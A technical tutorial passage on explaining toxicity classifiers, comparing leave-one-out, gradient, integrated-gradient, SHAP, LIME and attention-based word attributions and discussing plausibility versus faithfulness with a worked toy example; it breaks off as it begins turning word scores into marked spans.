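# Extracting rationales from toxicity classifiers, and testing whether they are faithful

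## What a toxicity classifier does and what it means to explain its decision

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. News sites and platforms use such models to sort comments for moderation, and researchers use them to measure abuse in large collections of text. The best known is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026). The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Alternatives include Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, and language models such as Llama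 Guard, which take the definition of harm as part of the prompt.

By default, all these classifiers return a result for the whole comment, without indicating which words produced it. Rationale extraction methods are used to recover that information from the trained classifier. They score each word and mark the highest-scoring words as the toxic part, so the classifier needs no training data in which people have marked toxic words. The marked words may not be the ones the classifier relied on, and it is surprisingly hard to determine whether they are.

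### From comment to decision

Software first splits the comment into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, though the Perspective model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reads bytes instead. A neural network then turns the tokens into vectors and combines them into a single vector $h$ for the comment. *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) uses a recurrent network that reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state at each one, and $h$ is the state after the last token. BERT, the pre-trained network behind many later classifiers, puts a special token in front of the comment and uses the vector at that position as $h$.

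The final layer multiplies $h$ by learned weights and adds a constant, the bias. The result is a raw score, the logit $z$, which can be any number. The logistic function squeezes it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and every positive logit gives more.

The arithmetic is easy to see in a toy classifier with a bias of −3, a weight of +4 each for "stupid" and "idiot", and a weight of 0 for every other word. "You stupid idiot" has the logit −3 + 4 + 4 = 5 and the probability 0.993. "You idiot" has the logit 1 and the probability 0.731, and a comment with neither word has the logit −3 and the probability 0.047. The best moderation system before 2017 was also a logistic regression, but it used short character sequences and had vastly more weights. The toy classifier's vocabulary is realistic too, since Pavlopoulos, Sorensen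 and colleagues, in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), found "stupid" and "idiot" among the stretches of text that people most often marked as toxic.

Someone must pick a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. The toy classifier flags "You idiot" at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Researchers using Perspective often choose an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues object that the score has no stable meaning, because Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of readers would take offence. In 2017, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepted comments below the lower one, rejected comments above the upper one, and sent the rest to a human moderator. Moderators were baffled when asked to set the two thresholds, so the researchers instead asked what share of comments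 they could check by hand.

### Why labels for whole posts are plentiful

A classifier learns its weights from examples with post-level labels, which are human judgements of whether a whole post is toxic. Ordinary moderation produces these labels as a by-product. The 2017 classifier learned from about 1.45 million comments that moderators had already accepted or rejected on Gazzetta, a Greek sports news portal.

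Span-level labels mark the words or characters that make a post toxic, and people have to be paid to produce them. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, started with 1.2 million posts that had post-level labels. About 30,000 of these had been rated toxic by at least half of their original raters. The team drew 11,000 of those at random and hired three raters per post to highlight the toxic parts, so about 1% of the collection got span-level labels. Roughly 5,000 of the 11,000 posts still ended up with no marked characters, because a majority of the raters did not agree on any. Some toxicity cannot be traced to particular words, as when a sarcastic post implies that people of a certain origin are inferior.

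Disagreement between annotators makes span-level labels harder to collect, but it probably does not explain why they are scarce. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts with both post-level and span-level labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement is 0.49 on the marked words and lower, at 0.42, on the post-level labels. Cost seems to be the bigger obstacle. *ToxiTrace*, a 2026 method for Chinese, addresses the lack of span-level labels by having a language model tidy up spans that a classifier proposes.

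An attribution score is a number given to each word for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A rationale is the set of words offered as the reason for a decision. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such explanations, defines rationales as "snippets that support outputs". A rationale marked by people is called a human rationale. Software can also compute a rationale from a model, usually by keeping the few words with the highest attribution scores. A toxic span is a continuous stretch of text marked as toxic. In the post "Youre an idiot.", the human-marked span is "idiot", which covers characters 9 to 13, counting from zero.

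### Highlighting "for free"

The 2017 classifier included an early version of rationale extraction. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added an attention mechanism, a small sub-network that gives each token a weight, with the weights in a comment summing to 1. The final layer then used the weighted sum of all the hidden states instead of the last state alone. The weights were meant to improve classification, but because there is one per word, they can also be displayed as a heat map over the comment. The researchers described this highlighting as coming "for free" because the training data contained no highlighted text.

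To evaluate the heat maps, the researchers had five annotators re-moderate 1,500 comments and mark suspicious snippets. On the 841 comments with at least one mark, they compared each word's attention weight with the share of annotators who had marked it. Attention weights matched the human marks better than either random scores or a list that scored each word by how often comments containing it had been rejected.

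In 2021 Pavlopoulos and colleagues brought the idea to a shared task, a competition in which many teams run systems on the same data. Teams could either train on span-level labels or extract rationales from classifiers trained on post-level labels, and most chose to train on the span-level labels.

The 2017 paper describes attention as detecting the words that most affect the classifier's decision, and the 2021 organisers wanted to help moderators by highlighting the spans that made the system call a post toxic. Both aims concern the classifier, but both projects tested their results by measuring agreement with people.

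### Plausible and faithful

The words that make a comment toxic to a reader can differ from the words that moved this particular classifier. If the toy classifier receives "You pathetic idiot", a reader would probably mark "pathetic idiot", but "pathetic" has a weight of 0 and contributed nothing. If it receives "I felt stupid afterwards", the probability is 0.731 entirely because of "stupid", although no reader would find the comment toxic. The words a reader would mark are the same whichever classifier is running, and a post with no toxic span may not have any. An explanation of the classifier's decision depends on its weights, and there is one for every output, including the mistaken ones.

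Most work since *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) has used its definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers usually measure the plausibility of highlighted words by their agreement with human rationales.

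Highlights can easily look right and still be unfaithful. In the 2021 shared task, a simple list of offensive words came within six points of the winning system on agreement with human annotations. If that list's matches were shown next to any toxicity classifier's decision, they would look like a reasonable explanation, even though they were produced without the classifier.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) provides a less contrived example. It trains a BERT classifier with an extra penalty that pulls attention towards the words annotators marked. On HateXplain, plausibility, measured by the overlap between attention and human rationales, rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539. Comprehensiveness, the fall in predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed, dropped from 0.447 to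 0.417, where higher is better. A companion measure, which keeps only the highlighted words, improved, so it would be too strong to call the new highlights unfaithful. The evidence on faithfulness was therefore mixed despite the large gain in plausibility, and someone looking only at the highlights could not have known this.

Conversely, a rationale can look wrong because the classifier is wrong. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and computed the average importance of each word to the result. "Jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" were all in the top 20. These words are not hateful in themselves, but the ranking describes the classifier fairly well. On 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing identity words, which the researchers assumed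 to be free of hate speech, the classifier was right only 78% of the time. News articles differ from Gab posts in many ways, so that figure alone does not show that the identity words caused the errors. But when the researchers deleted those words from the training and test texts, accuracy rose to about 90%.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by eye

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided gold labels, because these reflect people's expectations about what the model *should* have done, and an explanation method has to work on incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

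A faithfulness test is supposed to establish whether a classifier uses the words people would mark, so we shouldn't assume it does, even if that is plausible for an accurate classifier. The assumption is weakest on the classifier's errors, where an explanation is most useful.

Whether an explanation helps users succeed at a task is also a poor test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

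Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that for some inputs it will not match that reasoning. Anyone who wants to show that a method is "not faithful" can therefore expect to find a counterexample, and by 2020 many researchers were doing this. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

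A full list of the toy classifier's weights and its bias describes it completely, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful when the model is simple enough to write down. A rationale leaves out information even for a model this simple. Marking "stupid" and "idiot" in "You stupid idiot" correctly identifies the words that raised the score, but doesn't show that either word alone would have put the score above a threshold of 0.5.

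Researchers still disagree about what makes one explanation more faithful than another. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for that reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures, including comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original, and that the explanation's purpose has to determine them. This seems right, and it means that anyone who calls an explanation faithful needs to name the test they used.

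### What each use requires

If the purpose is to label spans, for instance to build a dataset or to show a moderator the bad sentence in a long comment, only plausibility matters. The classifier is used only to find text that people would mark, and a word list that found it equally well would be just as useful.

Debugging a classifier requires faithful explanations. A developer who wants to know why it flags harmless posts needs to find the words that influenced the decision but should not have, and an explanation tuned to look sensible will tend to hide them. Kennedy and colleagues were able to reduce their classifier's dependence on identity words because the explanations had revealed it.

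Reasons given to the people a decision affects also need to be faithful, since "we removed your comment because of these words" is a factual claim about the decision. US credit law similarly requires a lender that turns down an application to state its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read both the rules and their purpose as requiring that those reasons accurately reflect the basis of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Plausibility still has some value, because people have to be able to follow the reason they are given. But an implausible reason can also be useful if it is faithful, since a commenter who learns that a post was removed over the word "muslim" has a good ground for appeal.

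## Giving each word a score: attention, gradients and word removal

Attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to one prediction by a BERT film-review classifier. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with good reviews could not have told from these scores whether this example supported the suspicion.

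The methods differ because "how much a word contributed" can mean the fall in the output when the word is removed, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the word's embedding, or the word's fair share of a total. These quantities are usually close for a comment with a single insult, but they can be far apart when a comment contains two insults and either alone would make it look toxic.

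In the toy classifier, each insult adds 4 to the logit, and "You stupid idiot" has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993. In the formulas below, $f$ is the classifier's output, either the probability or the logit. The toy scores use the probability unless stated otherwise.

### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. Software runs the classifier on the whole comment $x$ and then on a copy $x_{-i}$ without word $i$. The word's score is the fall in the output:

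$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Scoring a comment of $n$ words by removing one word at a time takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier. A word's score is positive if the word raised the output and negative if the word lowered it.

Removing either insult from "You stupid idiot" lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.731, so leave-one-out gives each insult a score of 0.262. "You" scores 0. These scores are easy to explain to a commenter because each is the drop in the classifier's output when that word is removed. But the two insults' scores add up to only 0.524, while removing both insults lowers the probability by 0.946, to 0.047. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so it leaves the other 0.422 unassigned.

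This gets worse if we change the toy classifier to add 4 to the logit when a comment contains at least one insult, however many there are. "You stupid idiot", "You stupid" and "You idiot" now all have a probability of 0.731. Both insults therefore score 0, the same as "You", and the scores don't show why the classifier flagged the comment.

### Gradients

A neural network receives each token as an embedding, a vector $x_i$ of several hundred numbers. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ measures how fast the output $f$ changes with each of those numbers. One forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, give the gradients for every token in the comment.

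The gradient for each token is a vector, which can be reduced to a single score in several ways. The L2 norm $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$ is its length, and the L1 norm is the sum of its absolute values. Neither can be negative, so a high score shows that the output is sensitive to the token, but not whether the token made the comment look more or less toxic. The mean of the components keeps the sign, but positive and negative components can cancel, so the gradient (3, −3) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 4.2. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial cue words in Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels and trained BERT to depend on them. Each norm ranked a single cue word first in 99% of comments, while the mean did so in fewer than half.

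Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

Gradient-times-input estimates how far the output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output kept changing at its current rate. Unlike a norm, this score can be positive or negative.

In the toy classifier, each word's input is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient of the probability is then the word's weight $w_i$ times the slope of the logistic curve, $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.993 the slope is 0.0066, so each insult, with a weight of 4, scores 0.0066 × 4 = 0.027. Removing one insult lowers the probability by ten times as much. The output is saturated, meaning that the logistic curve is almost flat at this probability, so a small change to either insult's input has little effect on the output, but a large change has a substantial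 one. Gradient scores for insults are therefore lowest in the most obviously toxic comments.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The user picks a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of zero vectors. Software then moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the comment, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

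$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the toy classifier, the line runs from a comment with no insult (logit −3) to "You stupid idiot" (logit 5). The slope of the logistic curve is 0.045 at the start, peaks at 0.25 where the logit crosses 0, and drops to 0.0066 at the end. The slope averages 0.118 along the line, so each insult gets a score of 0.118 × 4 = 0.473.

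The two scores add up to 0.946, the total change from the baseline. This always holds for integrated gradients, apart from small errors due to the finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and they report that the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Integrated gradients uses a straight line from the baseline to the comment, though other paths also give scores with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argued that only the straight line always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they propose new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. A more practical concern for text is that a point halfway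 between a zero vector and the embedding of "idiot" generally corresponds to no word, so many of the gradients come from inputs that were not in the classifier's training data.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words. Imagine adding the words to an empty comment one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the output:

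$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. In the toy classifier, whichever insult is added first raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.731, a gain of 0.684. The second adds another 0.262. Each insult is added first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.684 + 0.262) / 2 = 0.473.

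Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods under this scheme and named the scores SHAP. They showed that, among methods that give each word a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores and a base value sum to the model's output; an absent word scores zero; and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context.

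An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset of the words. A comment of $n$ words therefore takes $2^n$ runs, which is more than a million for 20 words, so software uses a sample of subsets instead. The classifier also needs some input where words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given only the words in $S$, but for text most software puts a neutral token in the gaps. Many of the resulting fragments are unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the scores.

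Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in the toy classifier because the two insults are interchangeable, but they can differ in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the line between the baseline and the input, while Shapley values give half to each variable. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

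### LIME

LIME approximates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one comment with a linear model. Software makes many copies of the comment with random words missing. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the usual sampling: the software picks the number of words to drop at random, then picks which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a weighted regression:

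$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \pi_i \big(y_i - \beta^\top z_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the output for copy $i$, and $z_i$ contains a one for each word the copy kept, a zero for each word removed, and a constant for the intercept. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The last term discourages large coefficients, and each word's coefficient is its score.

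LIME runs the classifier once per altered copy of a comment, so using more copies takes more compute. Bastings and colleagues compared 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies. With BERT and a single cue word planted in the toxicity comments, LIME ranked the cue first in 67% of comments with 100 copies and in 98% with 1,000. Too small a sample can therefore make the scores unreliable by itself.

For the toy classifier, we can ignore the penalty on large coefficients and the word "You", which leaves four versions of the comment. If all four have equal weight, each insult scores 0.473, the same as its Shapley value. But the fitted line predicts 1.10 for the comment with both insults, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.153 for the comment with neither, where the classifier returns 0.047. If the versions nearest to the original have most of the weight, each insult's score moves towards the leave-one-out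 value of 0.262. LIME's scores therefore depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the same regression return Shapley values, and they call this method Kernel SHAP. For a ten-word comment, a copy that lacks either one word or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that lacks five has a weight of 0.0014. The first two weights are equal because a word's effect on its own is as informative as its effect when added to all the others. LIME gives a copy that lacks nine words much less weight than a nearly complete one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two weightings divide non-linear effects between features quite differently.

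### Why the methods disagree about two insults

The table shows how the score of "idiot" changes when the commenter adds a second insult.

| Method | "You idiot" | "You stupid idiot" | Cost for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.684 | 0.262 | $n+1$ runs |
| Gradient times input | 0.786 | 0.027 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.684 | 0.473 | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
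| Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.473 | $2^n$ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |
| LIME | 0.684 | 0.262 to 0.473 | 1 run per copy, often 1,000 or more |

The methods give a single insult nearly the same score, but when the comment contains two insults, the highest score is almost 18 times the lowest, even though the classifier and the comment are the same for every method. A system that marks every word scoring above 0.3 would mark both insults if it used Shapley values and neither if it used leave-one-out.

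The disagreement arises because the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit. Each insult adds exactly 4 to the logit whatever else the comment contains, so leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give it a score of 4 when applied to the logit. Real networks also transform their inputs nonlinearly and combine them before the logit, so scoring the logit instead of the probability removes only part of the problem. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same BERT toxicity classifiers in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) and got spans of very different quality.

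The scores in the table are all correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out is the relevant score for a moderator who wants to know whether the comment would have passed without "idiot". The probability would have been 0.731, still above a threshold of 0.7. Shapley values are more useful for finding every word that contributed, because an insult can still get a high score when another insult would keep the probability high without it. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, which is hard to relate to anything a commenter could have written.

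### Attention weights

Attention weights need no extra computation, because the classifier produces them on the way to its output. In an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, the attention sub-network turns the hidden state $h_t$ of each token $t$ into a raw score $u_t$ and then into a weight $\alpha_t$:

$$u_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_s \exp(u_s)}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

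Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot distinguish words that raise the toxicity score from words that lower it. They also sum to 1 even in a harmless comment, so some word still gets the highest weight.

BERT computes many sets of weights. Each of its layers contains several attention heads working in parallel, and in each head every token has weights over all the others. For classification the relevant ones usually belong to the special token in front of the comment. With $q$ as a query vector computed from that token, $k_t$ as a key vector computed from token $t$, and $d$ as their length, a head's weights are

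$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}$$

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so researchers have to reduce 144 sets of attention weights to one. They usually take the average or the maximum over the heads, often in the last layer only, and the two can produce different heat maps. In a film review that Lopardo and colleagues show, both the average and the maximum gave the highest score to "popular", but none of the five gradient and LIME variants in the comparison did.

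### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They reasoned that if this were true, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. They trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions, for classification, question answering and inference between sentences. The classification tasks covered film reviews, news topics and medical records, among others, but not toxicity.

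Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspected that the LSTM's hidden states caused the low correlations. The hidden state for one word also depends on the words around it, so the attention weight on that state doesn't measure the importance of that word alone.

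They then changed the attention weights directly while leaving the rest of the network alone. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny. Next they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and they found such weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 with both.

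An attention version of the toy classifier helps explain this. Let $\theta \cdot h_t$, the logit that each hidden state would produce alone, be −3 for "You" and 5 for each insult. With weights of 0 on "You", 0.9 on "stupid" and 0.1 on "idiot", the logit is 5 and the heat map highlights "stupid". Swapping the weights on the two insults highlights "idiot" instead, but the logit is still 5. In a bidirectional LSTM, the state at "You" also encodes the rest of the comment, so its logit might be near 5 too. All the weight could then move to "You" without changing the decision.

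Jain and Wallace found an exception. When the classifier identified a patient as diabetic from medical records, changing the attention usually changed the output, probably because a few words are strong evidence of diabetes. The same could be true of toxicity, since one slur may be enough to classify a text as toxic, but their experiments cannot confirm this. They also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, that unimportant words add noise to $\tau$, and that a text may have several valid explanations.

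Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could offer *an* explanation without being the only one. The toy example partly supports them, since a heat map that highlights "stupid" is not wrong merely because another could highlight "idiot". A heat map is harder to defend if the weight could just as well fall on "You".

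They ran four tests of their own on LSTM classifiers:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news tasks this barely reduced F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1: it went from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention did little work there, so shuffling it could not prove much.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For film-review sentences it varied little. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace look less remarkable.
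- They passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible.

The last test showed that a model can perform as well as the original with clearly different attention. One such model reached an F1 of 0.906 on long film reviews, slightly above the original's 0.902. But the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave adversarial weights to the simpler network, its F1 dropped to 0.503 on the diabetes task and held up only on an anaemia task. They concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, but warned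 researchers against reading it as the one faithful account of a prediction. On faithfulness, the two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest.

### The orthogonal LSTM

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the problem to hidden states that are too similar. When the states are nearly parallel, changing the attention weights barely changes their weighted average. The researchers measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in a text, which is 1 when all the states point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On long film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors.

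The heat maps were also implausible. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens.

Their orthogonal LSTM computes a provisional state $\hat h_t$ as usual, then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the earlier states:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top \bar h_t}{\bar h_t^\top \bar h_t}\,\bar h_t, \qquad \bar h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i$$

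If the earlier states add up to (1, 0) and the provisional state is (0.9, 0.4), the new state is (0, 0.4). A milder version, the diversity LSTM, keeps the ordinary equations and adds a penalty for conicity to the training objective.

Conicity on long film reviews fell to 0.18 with the orthogonal LSTM and 0.08 with the diversity LSTM. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially. Erasing the hidden states in order of attention also reversed decisions much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM, at least in text classification. In the diversity LSTM, attention agreed better with gradients on most datasets, and the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell to 3.1%. Accuracy often dropped by about a point, but with the orthogonal LSTM it dropped by five points on the diabetes records and almost nine on questions about news articles.

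These results show that a network can be designed so that its attention weights matter to the output. Even then, a weight does not fully correspond to one word, because a hidden state at right angles to the earlier ones can still carry information about earlier words. This approach also requires a new classifier, so it cannot explain one that a platform already runs.

Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, trained the orthogonal LSTM to detect toxicity on about 280,000 comments. It classified comments well, but its attention missed many more of the words that people had marked than SHAP did on a BERT classifier. They suspect that attention concentrates on one very toxic word, which is enough for the decision, and leaves little weight for the others. This is the problem of two insults again, because attention weights must sum to 1 and "stupid" can gain weight only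 if other words in the comment lose it.

### What later work concluded

Later researchers mostly became more cautious about attention but did not declare the dispute over. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* considered it unlikely to be resolved soon. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) took a firmer stance against attention, but it measured how well explanations improved people's understanding of a model rather than whether the explanations were faithful.

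Lopardo and colleagues used algebra instead of experiments to study a transformer with a single attention layer (BERT is also a transformer). A token adds $\alpha_t\, W_\ell v_t$ to the output of each head, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $v_t$ is a value vector computed from the token and $W_\ell$ contains the weights of the final layer. If $W_\ell v_t$ is 0, the token adds nothing however much attention it gets, and if it is negative, more attention on the token can lower the output. An attention heat map ignores the final layer, which gradients and LIME take into account. The proof covers one layer without the extra non-linear steps of a full transformer, so it does not establish how much attention differs from these methods in BERT. Lopardo and colleagues still recommend gradient and removal methods over attention, though they consider no method entirely satisfactory.

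Others tried to improve attention instead of replacing it, for instance by taking the length of the value vectors into account or by training attention to follow the words that people marked. But *Order in the Court* (2021) recalls that Bastings and Filippova had asked a year earlier why it matters whether attention is faithful when methods built to measure importance already exist. For a toxicity classifier, this question has no obvious answer, since gradients require only one extra backward pass. Attention remains useful for studying how information moves through a network. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models that disobey instructions to avoid a word, reports attention weights but treats them as a routing signal, not as direct evidence of which information the model used.

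### Settings that change the scores

Two people who use the same method on the same classifier can still get different scores, because each method leaves some choices open.

**Logit or probability.** In a classifier with one output, taking gradients of the probability instead of the logit changes the size of the scores but not their order. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every word in the comment. Leave-one-out also keeps its order, since a lower logit always means a lower probability. Integrated gradients can rank the words differently, because $p(1-p)$ varies along the line from the baseline to the comment and gives most weight to the stretch where the probability is near 0.5. Bastings and colleagues likewise found that the choice made little difference except for integrated gradients. With BERT and a baseline of mask tokens,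 integrated gradients ranked a single planted cue first in 69% of toxicity comments when computed on the logit and in 27% or 28% when computed on the probability.

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the comment and a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline is used. If the baseline for "You stupid idiot" already contained "stupid", that word would score 0 and "idiot" would score 0.262. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. For text, common candidates are zero vectors, the average embedding, and the embeddings of the mask, padding or unknown-word tokens. In the same test on the logit, the cue ranked first in 69% of comments with mask tokens as the baseline, 41% with zero vectors and 36% with padding tokens.

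Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all need a way to remove a word. Deleting it shifts the words that follow and can create a fluent sentence with another meaning, as when "You are not an idiot" loses its "not". Replacing it with a mask token keeps the other words in position, but BERT is trained with that token in pre-training and usually not in fine-tuning for toxicity detection. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME worked better in most cases with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, and that deletion was worse on average than either. The replacement is never quite neutral, and it affects the score. Lopardo and colleagues show that, in their one-layer network, LIME gives a word a score near zero when the word and its replacement have similar effects, even if both effects are large.

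**Joining subwords.** BERT often splits rare words into pieces, and it is likely to split disguised spellings such as "id10t" too. Gradients and attention score each piece separately, so the scores have to be combined into one per word. Suppose the two pieces of one word score 0.30 and 0.10, and an undivided word scores 0.25. The split word ranks higher if we add its scores (0.40) or take the maximum (0.30), but lower if we average them (0.20). Adding is the natural choice for integrated gradients and Shapley values because it preserves the total, though it can favour words with many pieces. Leave-one-out and LIME can avoid combining scores by removing all the pieces of a word together.

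## Turning word scores into marked spans

An attribution method gives every word in a comment a score, even "and", so software needs a rule for which words to highlight. In the post "Because he's a moron and a bigot", from the 2021 shared task, annotators marked "moron" and "bigot". Khan, Ma and Vosoughi (2021), in *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, print the post without the second "a", but the character positions they list for "bigot" fit only if it is there. Suppose an attribution method gives the words these scores, which sum to 1:

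| Because | he's | a | moron | and | a | bigot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

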